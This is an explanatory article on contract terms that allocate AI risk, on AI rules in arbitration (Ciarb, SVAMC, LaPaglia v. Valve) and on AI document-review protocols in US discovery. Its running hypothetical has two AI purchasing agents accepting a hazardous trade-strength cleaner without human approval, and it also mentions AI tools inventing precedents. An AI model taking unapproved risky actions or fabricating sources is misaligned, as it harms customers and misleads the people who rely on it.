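# Contracts over AI risk between parties that each use AI

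## What a contract can do about AI risk

Contracts over AI risk are agreements in which two parties that both use artificial intelligence settle how each may use it and who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Companies make them with suppliers and with the firms whose models they rent. Opponents in a lawsuit make them for the length of one case, and governments include them in their purchase contracts. Lawyers developed most of the terms earlier, for goods, services and ordinary software. These contracts matter more than usual at the moment because the European Union has postponed some of its main AI rules and the United States has only a patchwork of state laws.

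Suppose a chain of hardware shops orders its stock through an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as buying as well as produce text. When household drain cleaner runs low, the agent orders more. The supplier's sales agent finds none in the warehouse and offers a trade-strength version at the same price, with a product code that differs by one letter. The purchasing agent accepts, and no person at either firm looks at the order. The bottles go on the shelf next to the household kind, and a customer burns her hand. Both agents run on the same language model, which the two firms rent separately from a third.

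That third firm is the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it to others. The retailer and the supplier are deployers, since each uses the system in its own business. Each is also the other's counterparty, meaning the other side of an agreement. Three contracts connect the firms: the supply agreement between the retailer and the supplier, and a separate contract between each deployer and the provider on the provider's business terms. The customer is a third party, someone the AI affected who signed none of these contracts. Her purchase at the till was a contract with the retailer, but a flatmate who used the same bottle would have no contract with any of the firms.

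The retailer may not even have to pay for the bottles. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, has drafted a model law on automated contracting that national legislatures may adopt. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites its rule that a firm using an automated system is responsible for the system's deals unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. That exception might apply to a supplier that had sold this retailer only household cleaner for years.

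### Terms that move money after a loss

A warranty is a promise that a fact is true or that a product will perform as stated, with a remedy if it does not. If the supplier warranted that its goods would match the retailer's specification, the retailer can claim for the wrong bottles. A similar promise about the AI is harder to get. About two years after ChatGPT's launch, the lawyers Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that vendors often disclaimed any warranty that outputs were accurate and warned deployers to verify them independently. Under such terms, the provider does not promise the retailer that the agent will pick the right bottle.

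An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses, usually from claims that third parties bring. If the customer sues the retailer over an injury, and the supplier has given the retailer an indemnity for injuries from its goods, the supplier covers the retailer's losses. AI providers also give indemnities, but narrow ones. According to the same IAPP article, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI offered to cover paying customers mainly against claims that an output infringed somebody's intellectual property, on conditions such as following the product instructions exactly. A business that uses the AI might owe the provider an indemnity in return, for claims arising from that use. On such terms, the retailer could end up paying the provider's legal costs over a burned hand and receiving nothing for its own losses, because the injury is not an intellectual property claim.

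A liability cap is the most one party can owe the other under the contract, often the fees of the last twelve months. If the retailer pays the provider $60,000 a year and the recall, damages and lost sales come to $2 million, the retailer recovers only $60,000 under such a cap, even if it proves that the provider was at fault. Parties therefore argue a good deal over exceptions to the cap, such as breach of confidentiality, deliberate wrongdoing or a particular indemnity. Charkoudian and Tene found vendors that capped or excluded their own liability for indirect and consequential loss but left the customer's unlimited. A customer could get better terms by buying a more expensive plan.

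All these promises are worth only what the promisor can pay, so a contract may also include an insurance requirement, which obliges a party to hold a policy of a stated kind and size. How much this helps depends on what the policy excludes.

### Terms that direct conduct before one

A use restriction forbids certain uses of an AI system. The supply agreement could have barred either agent from substituting one product for another, or from ordering anything with a hazard label without a person's approval. One sentence containing either restriction would have kept the drain cleaner off the shelf, if the firms had configured their agents to follow it.

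An audit right lets a party inspect the other's systems, records or tests. With one, the retailer could have asked to see how often the sales agent offered substitutes and what it treated as equivalent. A flow-down clause requires a party to pass the same duty or protection on to its own suppliers or customers. In a chain of firms, the other terms often depend on this clause. For example, the supplier might promise the retailer complete logs of its agent's dealings. Some providers offer a "zero data retention" option and keep no record of requests and responses for customers who choose it. If the supplier has chosen that option and set up no logging of its own, it will have no logs to give the retailer.

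Many of the terms in AI addenda, which lawyers now attach to older agreements, also belong here. The IAPP article lists requests that a vendor keep event logs, report reliability or security problems, and have the system overseen by humans who can reverse a decision. Customers promise to keep sensitive personal information out of their prompts.

The two kinds of term overlap in their effects. An indemnity can change conduct without mentioning it, because a firm that must pay for every wrong order has a reason to check its orders. And a party that breaks a use restriction usually pays damages, up to the cap. But a firm can honour an indemnity in full by paying and leaving the agent unchanged, while a duty of human approval requires it to have a person give that approval.

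### Why AI strains these tools

A laboratory can test a sample from a pallet of bottles to check whether the pallet meets its specification, but an agent that has ordered correctly ten thousand times may still order the wrong thing when given almost the same request. Reed and colleagues attribute this difficulty to a division of labour in which the human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. The agent may recruit other AI systems, and its behaviour can shift as its interactions accumulate. No careful provider would give a warranty that the agent "will order correctly". The parties would have to agree on an error rate and a test for measuring it, and decide whether a hazardous error counts the same as a harmless one.

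The system also changes after signing, and a deployer that tested the agent in March may be running a different model in June. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) addresses this for systems that influence decisions about people in fields such as employment, lending and housing. From 1 January 2027, a developer (the act's word for the provider) must notify deployers of any material update, which includes a change to model parameters or default settings that is likely to affect the outputs in a relevant way. The notice must come "within a reasonable time", so it may come after the change. The act does not cover purchasing agents, so their deployers get whatever notice the contract provides for.

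Inspection is of limited help because no firm in the chain sees the whole system. The provider knows how its model tends to fail but has little idea what it is used for. The deployer has the opposite problem, and often another firm between them has adapted the model for purchasing. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the deployer: firms keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality; a firm may not realise it has created a risk; or the risk arises only when the parts interact. The drain cleaner may well be an example of the third. A sales agent that offers close substitutes and a purchasing agent that accepts them at the right price might each pass every test when tested alone. An auditor also cannot rely on the model's own explanation of what happened, because it need not be true. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says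 it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision.

A purchasing clerk's mistake is confined to one company, but if a model update makes agents too ready to accept substitutes, every deployer of that model has the fault at once. Even with liability capped, a provider with 4,000 deployers on the retailer's terms could owe $240 million. The best argument for caps is that a provider with unlimited liability to all of them could owe more than any insurer would cover. But caps leave the remaining loss with deployers who had no means of preventing it.

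### Who is bound, and who can still sue

A contract binds only those who agree to it. The retailer and the supplier cannot oblige the provider to keep logs through a term in their own contract. In many legal systems they can give outsiders the benefit of a promise, but they cannot impose burdens on them or waive their claims.

The injured customer can sue under tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, or under a statute, whatever the firms have agreed. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, will widen one such route from 9 December 2026 by covering software, AI and updates. Its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, and leave the injured person free to claim under contract or fault as well, where national law allows. Several firms can be liable for the same damage, each for the whole of it, so the customer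 can collect from whichever of them she can reach, and the $60,000 cap is no defence against her. The contract governs how the firms divide the cost afterwards. For example, according to the *EU product liability directive 101 chart*, a final manufacturer and a very small maker of a software component can agree to limit the manufacturer's right to recover from that maker.

A party with a claim may still struggle to win it. Negligence depends on what a firm could have foreseen and what precautions it took, and Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless somebody can explain the system. The directive should make claims easier to win in Europe, because its features include disclosure duties and presumptions of defect, according to Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025). Legislators can also limit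 how firms divide liability between them. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* shows that Colorado has made certain indemnities void.

### Two ideas from economics

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a given loss most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, made the idea central to the study of accident law. If that party bears the loss, it will take the precautions that are worth their cost. For the drain cleaner, the least-cost avoider seems to be the supplier. It knows which of its products are dangerous and could block substitutions between strengths with a line of configuration, whereas the retailer would have to pay someone to check changed product codes, and the provider doesn't know that either firm sells drain cleaner. But if a model update caused the error, thousands of deployers would each have to guard against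 a fault that the provider could correct once. The least-cost avoider therefore depends on the failure, but a standard liability cap applies to nearly all failures alike. Reed and colleagues want regulators to assign responsibility by each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, which is close to the same test. Contracts don't inherently tend to follow it. Providers negotiate individually only with their largest customers, and two firms can agree on terms that suit them both but harm a third party.

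A contract is incomplete when it has no term for something that later happens. All long contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything and must pay lawyers to draft terms for what they do foresee. It then matters who has the power to decide what the contract leaves open, which economists since Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart have called residual control. The supply agreement had no term on substitutions, so two agents decided. Under the provider's terms, the provider usually decides, because it runs the model and can change it. A sensible AI clause will therefore often set a procedure where it cannot set a result. For example, it may require advance notice of an update, with time to test it and a right to stay on the old version for some months.

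### The law in force in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive statute on the subject, but only part of it applies so far. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for general-purpose models, the kind that both agents run on, have applied since August 2025, and most of the act has applied since August 2026. Nine practices are now illegal, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring credit, do not apply until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. EU legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that firms would use to show compliance. Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained in *A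 Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU had merely delayed the duties.

The United States has no general federal AI statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms and override state laws, but on 1 December the technology trade association CCIA (2026) was still calling for a consistent national approach. CCIA counted AI bills in nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for developers of the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

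A presidential order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department joined an AI developer's suit against Colorado's first AI act (Holland & Knight, 2026), which never took effect. Its narrower replacement starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Both cover decisions about individuals in hiring, lending, housing, education and health care.

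Colorado's act also relies on contract terms. A chatbot that answers consumers' questions falls outside the act if nobody markets or configures it for the decisions the act covers and an acceptable use policy, a type of use restriction, forbids using its output in them. None of these AI rules requires the retailer or the supplier to have a person look at the drain cleaner order, so if either firm wants that, it has to negotiate for it.

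## Arbitration: opposing parties agree rules for each other's AI

If the shop chain and its supplier disagree about who pays for the drain cleaner, they may have to go to private arbitrators instead of a court. Many commercial contracts require this in an arbitration clause. The arbitrators, together known as the tribunal, make a binding decision called the award. Courts enforce awards and seldom review whether they were right.

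Lawyers on both sides of such a case will probably use AI, perhaps to search the two agents' logs or draft submissions. According to *Practical Realities Of AI In International IP Arbitration* (2026), an article by the law firm Bracewell, predictive tools can estimate how a particular arbitrator will rule, and litigation funders already use them to choose which cases to back. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers arbitrations, offers a tool called AI Arbitrator, and AI already handles some construction, maritime and domain-name disputes under human oversight.

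Little binding law covers any of this so far. *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* argues for model clauses and treats the gap as an opportunity, since arbitration rests on consent and the parties can regulate themselves. Arbitration is also about as favourable a setting as these rules will get. Each side has a motive to watch the other, and a neutral person is already in charge who can respond to a breach while the case is still running. If two parties can't get each other to follow AI rules in arbitration, they will probably do worse in ordinary commerce.

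### What the Ciarb guideline asks for

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body, has published ready-made rules in its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025, updated that September). The guideline applies to a case only if the parties or the tribunal adopt it. The applicable law and the rules of the institution administering the case take precedence over it.

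Under its general recommendations, parties and arbitrators are only "encouraged" to make reasonable enquiries about a tool, weigh its benefits against its risks and find out the relevant law. One firmer recommendation is that using AI does not reduce anybody's responsibility unless the tribunal and the parties agree otherwise in writing, so a lawyer who files an invented precedent cannot blame the software. The exception could be useful if, for example, the supplier had to hand over 40,000 emails in another language. Both sides might accept machine translation and agree that nobody is responsible for individual mistranslated words.

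The tribunal's power over the parties' AI comes from its general power to run the case. It can give directions on AI use, appoint an AI expert to advise it, order disclosure and settle disagreements. It can also act without a request, after consulting the parties, if anyone's use of AI (or refusal to use it) threatens the integrity of the proceedings. When a party offers AI-generated material as evidence, the tribunal may ask how the output connects to documents already on the record. But arbitrators may not regulate "private use" that doesn't affect the proceedings and is generally allowed by the local courts. Ciarb does not define private use, but it presumably includes a lawyer rehearsing a cross-examination with a chatbot.

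Arbitrators get stricter advice about their own use of AI. They should not let it make decisions, and they should avoid delegating legal analysis, research or the interpretation of facts to it if the result could influence a ruling. Taken literally, this excludes nearly everything an arbitrator would want to use AI for. Arbitrators should also consult the parties before using an AI tool, and not use it if the parties disagree about it.

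### The two templates

Ciarb supplies two documents that turn this advice into obligations. The first is an agreement that the parties can sign on its own or include in their arbitration clause. The second is a procedural order, a tribunal's binding directions on how a case will run. The order has a short form, which only adopts the guideline, and a long form. The table lists what the agreement and the long order require of a party.

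| | Template agreement | Long-form procedural order |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Only tools the parties list or describe, and only for agreed tasks such as research or document review | No list of tools; special rules for each "High Risk AI Use" |
| Disclosure | The party's intention to use a tool, with its version and purpose | Prompt written notice of each High Risk use, naming the tool, the document or activity, and any passages that generative AI drafted |
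| Confidentiality | Keep confidential inputs confidential, redacting or anonymising where required or appropriate | Certify that the use gave no confidential information to an unauthorised party |
| Checking | Reasonable efforts to verify sources and accuracy, and to correct errors even after filing | No separate duty |
| Breach | Cooperate with the tribunal's investigation, including by handing over prompts; no stated penalty | No stated penalty |

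The guideline's rules for arbitrators include a duty to verify what an AI gives them, but its rules for parties contain no express duty to do the same. That duty appears only in the template agreement. A tribunal that signs the short order therefore has to rely on the general rule about responsibility when somebody files a false citation.

The agreement also has a flow-down clause, which requires each party to make its representatives and experts accept the same terms. The clause does not cover ordinary witnesses, although the guideline allows a tribunal to impose disclosure duties on them. Bracewell thinks this is a neglected problem, because a witness can use AI to study the issues in the case before testifying, which may change the testimony.

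Parties who sign the agreement as printed will run into some problems. It requires them to disclose the intended use of any permitted tool, and research is one of the permitted tasks. But a later clause preserves private use, so a lawyer could argue that her research was private and needed no disclosure. That clause refers to "this procedural order" even though it is part of an agreement, so it was probably copied from the other template. The last clause provides that the guideline prevails over the agreement wherever they conflict. The parties would do better to reverse this, because it lets a document full of "may" and "encouraged" override terms they negotiated.

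The long order depends on what counts as high-risk use, which it defines as any use that risks a breach of confidentiality, a compromise of data security, serious damage to the procedure or a "non-human influence on the award". Ciarb leaves the list of examples blank for the tribunal to fill in. If the tribunal also leaves it blank, one party could argue that every AI service on somebody else's servers is high risk, and the other that almost none is.

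Under the long order, a tribunal that wants to use AI in a high-risk way must first notify the parties. They have 14 days to file written views, and either may demand a hearing. The tribunal then has 14 days to issue a decision explaining how it will reduce the risks. If it misses that deadline, it cannot use the tool. The order allows the tribunal to go ahead after hearing a party's objection, whereas under the guideline an arbitrator should refrain when the parties disagree.

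### Whether to tell the other side

The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center (SVAMC), which promotes arbitration of technology disputes, published its own guidelines in 2024. Its one-sentence model clause adopts them as guiding principles for everyone in the case, so it works much like Ciarb's short order. SVAMC and Ciarb differ on disclosure.

SVAMC's draft guidelines offered two alternative rules on disclosing AI use, according to *SVAMC Issues Guidelines on Use of AI in Arbitration*. The first required disclosure only when three conditions were all met: somebody would rely on the AI's output in place of a primary source, the use could materially affect the proceeding, and the use was neither obvious nor expected. The second was far wider and covered any use of AI to prepare material documents, as well as any use that could materially affect the outcome. Specialists argued over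 the duty to disclose at events such as Paris Arbitration Week in March 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *From Draft to Published Version*. The final guidelines include neither rule and don't require disclosure by default, leaving it to case-by-case judgement.

When disclosure is appropriate, SVAMC asks for the tool's name, version and settings, a short description of how the party used it, and the complete prompt with its output, according to the law firm Freshfields. Ciarb's template agreement makes disclosure routine but requires less detail, and parties disclose prompts only if the tribunal investigates. The Ciarb guideline falls between the two. It allows a tribunal to order disclosure where AI could affect the evidence or the outcome, or where a party has delegated an express duty to AI.

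The case for mandatory disclosure is strongest for expert evidence. Bracewell describes *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 American case in which an expert had used an AI tool for calculations. The judge entered his own prompt into the same tool and could not reproduce them. If nobody had known about the tool, the expert's figures would have looked as if they came from an ordinary method. Disclosure can also protect the award, because a party that knew about a use of AI and did not object will have a harder time complaining about it after losing.

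Lawyers' main objection concerns work product, an American doctrine that lets a party withhold material reflecting its lawyer's analysis of the case. The other side could learn where to attack from a prompt such as "Find weaknesses in our argument that the product codes were clear." In *Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court found that prompts and outputs were protected. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), another court refused protection to a man who had prepared his defence with an AI tool before he hired a lawyer. Bracewell describes both rulings, which together suggest that the objection is sound for a lawyer's prompts but weak for a client's own. Tribunals outside the United States may apply other rules of privilege, but Freshfields expects parties and their lawyers to resist disclosing "internal" AI use regardless.

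Cost is a more mundane objection. Reed Smith's *International Arbitration Focus Newsletter AI in IA* points out that Ciarb's definition of an AI tool is broad enough to include the spell checker in Microsoft Word. Under the long order, each time a party discloses a high-risk use in a submission, its opponent has seven days to comment and the party has seven more to reply. A case with five main pleadings could have ten weeks of side argument about AI.

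Some of that argument would be tactical. A party with a weak case has an incentive to demand prompts, challenge the tool and build a record for attacking the award later. This is a serious problem with a general duty to disclose AI use, but less so with a narrow one. It seems sensible to require disclosure where AI has produced or altered evidence, such as an expert's calculation or a translated exhibit, and where the tribunal uses AI to reach a decision. Disclosure seems less necessary for legal research and drafting, because the opponent can look up the citations without knowing how they were found.

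### Clauses in real cases

Most arbitrations are confidential, so their procedural orders are hard to find. Many of the public ones come from the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers claims by foreign investors against states. The first procedural order in ICSID's *ENCORE Investment Group Limited (Malta) v. Republic of Türkiye*, from July 2025, has a section headed "Artificial Intelligence Tools". The first procedural orders in two other ICSID cases, *Nexo AG, NDS EOOD and Mirastar EOOD v. Republic of Bulgaria* (August 2025) and *Park Avenue Capital LLC v. Republic of Moldova* (November 2025), have no such section.

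The three orders are otherwise similar and share many headings. In the Bulgarian and Moldovan cases, the tribunal's secretary circulated a draft and the parties commented on it before the first session. A section on AI therefore seems to depend on someone in the case asking for one. The first session in the Moldovan case lasted 25 minutes, which would have left little time to debate a list of permitted tools.

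Three orders are too few to show how common AI clauses are, and specialists disagree. In the preface to a drafting sourcebook, the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA, 2025) listed AI among the topics that are "now commonplace" in arbitral procedure. Crowell & Moring's *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration Terms of Reference* called it unlikely that most parties or arbitrators were including AI clauses at the outset, though the firm expected this to change. Neither source gives a count, and both could be right, since lawyers can discuss a topic constantly and still leave it out of their orders.

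Arbitral institutions have mostly avoided requiring parties to agree rules on AI. The International Chamber of Commerce set up a task force in 2025, but it had not published its output when Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* appeared in February 2026. China's main international arbitration commission, CIETAC, issued guidelines in July 2025 suggesting that parties put AI terms in their arbitration clauses, but kept the guidelines separate from its rules. Nobody can show that an AI clause changes what lawyers do. Ciarb's *From Algorithms to Awards* acknowledges that even the amount of AI use is impossible to measure, because of confidentiality and the lack of a mandatory disclosure rule.

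### LaPaglia v. Valve

The best-known dispute about AI in arbitration concerns an arbitrator. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games on Valve's platform Steam, brought an arbitration in October 2023 under Steam's standard subscriber agreement (*Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, US District Court for the Southern District of California, 2025). He alleged breaches of competition law and estimated that he had overpaid by $3,266.72. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025.

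In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked the court to throw out the award. He complained that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent, refused to hear relevant evidence and "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. He based the third complaint on the contract, arguing in the filing, as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that it gave the power to decide to "a neutral arbitrator" and that an arbitrator who relied on AI had exceeded that power.

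His evidence, summarised in SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, was circumstantial. The 29-page award arrived 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, and contained statements about Roblox, cloud partnerships between Sony and Microsoft, and Chinese competition that were not in the record. The arbitrator had also mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish before a trip. A law clerk showed ChatGPT the paragraph on Roblox and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. ChatGPT answered that the awkward phrasing and redundancy suggested AI.

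That last item is very weak evidence. A chatbot has no record of what it wrote for other people and can only guess from the style, and people in a hurry also write awkward, redundant paragraphs. The facts from outside the record are better evidence, but an arbitrator who follows the games industry could already have known them.

On 9 December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without considering any of this. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over such a case, and the petition raised no question of federal law. The other basis for jurisdiction requires more than $75,000 to be at stake, and the award was for $0. The same threshold will keep many consumers with small claims out of federal court, regardless of how their arbitrator used AI.

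Valve told the court that a Washington state court had confirmed the award in June 2025. LaPaglia filed again in a California state court on 26 December, making the same allegation about AI. According to Bracewell, the petition was still pending in June 2026.

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported in June 2026 that a Canadian decision had, by contrast, set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, apparently for the first time. A challenge on this ground can therefore succeed. Law360 asked how anyone would detect overreliance in an award without glaring errors such as invented sources, and the LaPaglia petition doesn't show a good way to do it. The petition does give arbitrators a reason to keep quiet about AI, because Saydah's remark about ChatGPT became an exhibit against him, and an arbitrator who had said nothing would have been harder to challenge. Ciarb's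 template agreement requires the tribunal to disclose its AI use in advance and forbids it to delegate decisions, so it would at least have given LaPaglia an express promise to rely on. But he had Steam's standard terms, which an individual customer can hardly negotiate.

### Catching a breach by the other side

Some breaches are easier to catch than others. An invented precedent is easy to find because the other side's lawyers will look it up, as they would even without an AI clause. Undisclosed drafting by AI is much harder to prove.

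The hardest breach to find is probably also the one that parties fear most, which is the other side putting their confidential documents into an AI tool. If the supplier's lawyer uploads the retailer's confidential price lists to a public chatbot, the supplier's filings will look no different. The provider might have a record, but neither the agreement nor the tribunal's order binds the provider. A service with zero data retention would protect the price lists best, but it would also remove the evidence that the lawyer uploaded them. The long order's certificate of confidentiality depends on the honesty of the person who signs it, although a lawyer may think harder about signing a certificate than about a general duty.

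Ciarb's template agreement lets the tribunal investigate and requires the parties to help it reproduce an AI's output by disclosing their prompts. This resembles an audit right. It is useful while the evidence is fresh, but the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day, even without a model update, so a failure to reproduce an output does not prove that somebody lied about it.

If the tribunal finds a breach, Ciarb's guideline suggests that it hear the party's explanation, assess the effect on the proceedings and then choose a remedy. One option is an adverse inference, which means assuming that what a party withheld would have hurt its case. If an expert refuses to show how an AI tool produced his damages figure, the tribunal can reasonably infer that the figure is unreliable. But an adverse inference must concern a disputed fact, and there is none when a lawyer has used an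 unlisted tool to polish her grammar.

Costs orders are more flexible, because the tribunal can make the party in breach pay for the time its opponent wasted, whatever the breach was. English courts already do this. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which Bracewell also covers, a court ordered wasted costs over invented cases and referred counsel to the professional regulators. But a costs order covers only the expense of dealing with a breach. It would not compensate the retailer if a rival saw its prices, and Ciarb's template agreement sets no sum for that loss.

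Excluding evidence is the most severe of the usual remedies, and it can expose the award to challenge. In the United States, refusing to hear relevant evidence is a ground for attacking an award, and it was LaPaglia's second complaint. A cautious arbitrator will therefore often admit a doubtful report but give it little weight. If the tribunal itself is in breach, the parties have to go to court, where review of an award is narrow. Even so, experts told Law360 in mid-2026 that AI was contributing to a rise in challenges to awards.

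### People whose data are in the file

An arbitration file contains a lot of information about people who are not parties. In the Turkish case, ICSID's order requires each witness statement to include the witness's name, date of birth, and any past or present relations with the parties, their lawyers and the arbitrators. Anyone who uploads a statement to an AI tool also uploads these details. Documents that companies hand over may also contain staff emails and customer records. Ciarb warns that a third-party tool may store such material, learn from it and present it to other users.

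The orders give these people some protection. The parties in the Turkish and Moldovan cases agreed to obey data protection law and, where necessary, to notify the people whose data they process. The Moldovan order expressly includes witnesses and experts. When compliance depends on someone else in the case, the parties can raise it with that person or apply to the tribunal, but the orders give witnesses no such role. Under Ciarb's template agreement, the parties likewise make the promise to anonymise only to each other, and they can agree to relax it.

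If the retailer claims from the supplier what it paid the customer who burned her hand, her medical records will probably be among the exhibits. The two firms might agree that both may use AI to summarise the records, since neither loses anything by it. She could still rely on data protection law, but she would first have to learn of the arbitration, which is probably confidential.

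## Litigation: protocols for AI document review and confidential data

If their contract had no arbitration clause, the shop chain and its supplier would fight over the drain cleaner in court. In the United States, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, in a stage called discovery. The supplier might hold a million emails, chat messages and agent logs. Its lawyers could not afford to read them all, so they would use software to pick out the relevant ones, and the shop chain would never see the documents that the software rejected.

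In large cases, opponents therefore negotiate two agreements early, and the judge turns them into orders. An ESI (electronically stored information) protocol sets out how each side will search for documents and hand them over. A protective order limits what the receiving side may do with those documents, and some orders now restrict putting them into an AI tool. If the parties can't agree, each proposes its own wording and the judge decides.

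### From keywords to trained software

Lawyers used to narrow down large document collections mainly by keyword search. A search for "drain cleaner" misses an email that calls the product "the strong stuff" and can return irrelevant messages about the staff kitchen sink. In technology-assisted review (TAR), or predictive coding, lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses the sample to rank the rest by likely relevance. Lawyers then read the highest-ranked documents.

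Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, declared predictive coding "judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases". He knew of no earlier reported ruling on it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Judge Approves Predictive Coding Technology for eDiscovery*, his reasons included the volume of documents, the parties' agreement to use the method and the transparency of the process the defendant proposed. But the parties had not agreed on the details. The plaintiffs objected to the protocol, and a district judge upheld it in April 2012, according to K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

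### Measuring what the software missed

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Calculating it requires the number of relevant documents the search missed, which is unknown because nobody has read the documents it rejected. An elusion test estimates this number from a random sample of the rejected documents. The elusion rate is the share of rejected documents that are relevant.

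Suppose the supplier has 1,000,000 documents and its system selects 200,000, of which 160,000 are relevant. Lawyers read a random sample of 2,400 from the remaining 800,000 and find 24 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 24 ÷ 2,400, or 1%, which implies that the system missed about 8,000 relevant documents. Recall is 160,000 ÷ (160,000 + 8,000), or about 95%.

Another sample of the same size might have contained 18 relevant documents, or 31. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n documents is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), here about 0.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true elusion rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.4%. At those rates, the review missed between 4,800 and 11,200 relevant documents, and its recall was between 93% and 97%.

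This interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the lawyers reading the sample overlooked half of its relevant documents, the system actually missed about 16,000 relevant documents, and recall is 91%.

A low elusion rate can also be misleading when relevant documents are rare. Suppose the system had selected only 10,000 documents, 8,000 of them relevant, and the elusion rate among the other 990,000 had again been 1%. It would have missed 9,900 relevant documents, more than it found, and recall would be 45%.

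### The Broiler Chicken protocol

In an antitrust case against American chicken producers, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, the court decided who should run such a test and how. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018) set the rules with Maura Grossman, a special master who handled disputes over the search, in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*. A party using TAR had to name its software, describe how it would train the software and disclose which categories of documents it was leaving out. Its opponent then had seven days to raise concerns and could suggest training examples.

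Once a party believed it had found substantially all the relevant documents, it had to test the result:

1. It divided its documents into those that the review had marked relevant, those that a human reviewer had rejected, and those that the software had excluded from human review.
2. It drew 500 documents at random from the relevant ones, 500 from the human rejects and 2,000 from the software's rejects.
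3. It mixed the 3,000 together and gave them to a lawyer who knew the case, without telling her which group a document came from or how anyone had marked it.
4. The lawyer decided whether each document was relevant and, if so, whether it was privileged.
5. The party gave its opponent and the special master a table of her decisions showing each document's group, copies of any relevant documents it had missed (except privileged ones), and an estimate of recall.

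The two sides then discussed whether the search was substantially complete. If they disagreed, the special master decided, and either side could ask the court to review her decision.

The blind review is important because a lawyer who knows that the software rejected a document may be inclined to agree, especially when disagreeing makes more work for her own side. The order also tests documents that people rejected. If 10 of the 500 tested were relevant, that 2% would also lower the estimated recall. A party that used no software had to run a similar test, with 2,500 documents that people had rejected.

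Gilbert and Grossman set no recall threshold for an adequate review. Recall of 70% to 80% was "consistent with" one, but the parties also had to look at what the search had missed. Missing 8,000 copies of a trade newsletter matters less than missing one email in which a manager approves substituting trade-strength cleaner.

The protocol has two weak points. The lawyer who does the blind review works for the party being tested, and the opponent can't check her decisions to mark unproduced documents irrelevant because it receives no copies of them. The test also starts after the parties have filtered the collection by keywords or other criteria, and it assumes the filtered collection is adequate. If the keywords let through 70% of the relevant documents and the software finds 95% of those, the party will report recall of 95% although it has found only about 67%.

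The design spread to other cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) used similar wording in an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers.

### When generative AI makes the decision

A generative AI tool needs no marked examples to start. A lawyer writes a prompt describing the case and what counts as relevant, and the model applies it to each document. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues at the law firm Paul Hastings, 2026) explains that technology-assisted review (TAR) finds documents for a lawyer to judge, whereas generative AI can make that judgement itself.

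In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn first narrowed the collection to 204,444 documents with 25 keyword searches. It then used Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, to make the final relevance decisions, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human checkers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 30 June 2026.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her two reasons. The ESI order in the case required a party only to disclose that it intended to use TAR. Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR, and LinkedIn had disclosed it. She also held that a party seeking "discovery on discovery" must point to a specific deficiency in what its opponent produced, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents.

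The plaintiffs need evidence of a deficiency to get an elusion estimate, which is itself the most direct evidence of one. They would have to find a gap some other way, such as through a witness who had kept an email that LinkedIn should have produced. DLA Piper (2026) still recommends elusion, precision and recall as parts of a defensible AI workflow, but on this reasoning a party can calculate them without disclosing them.

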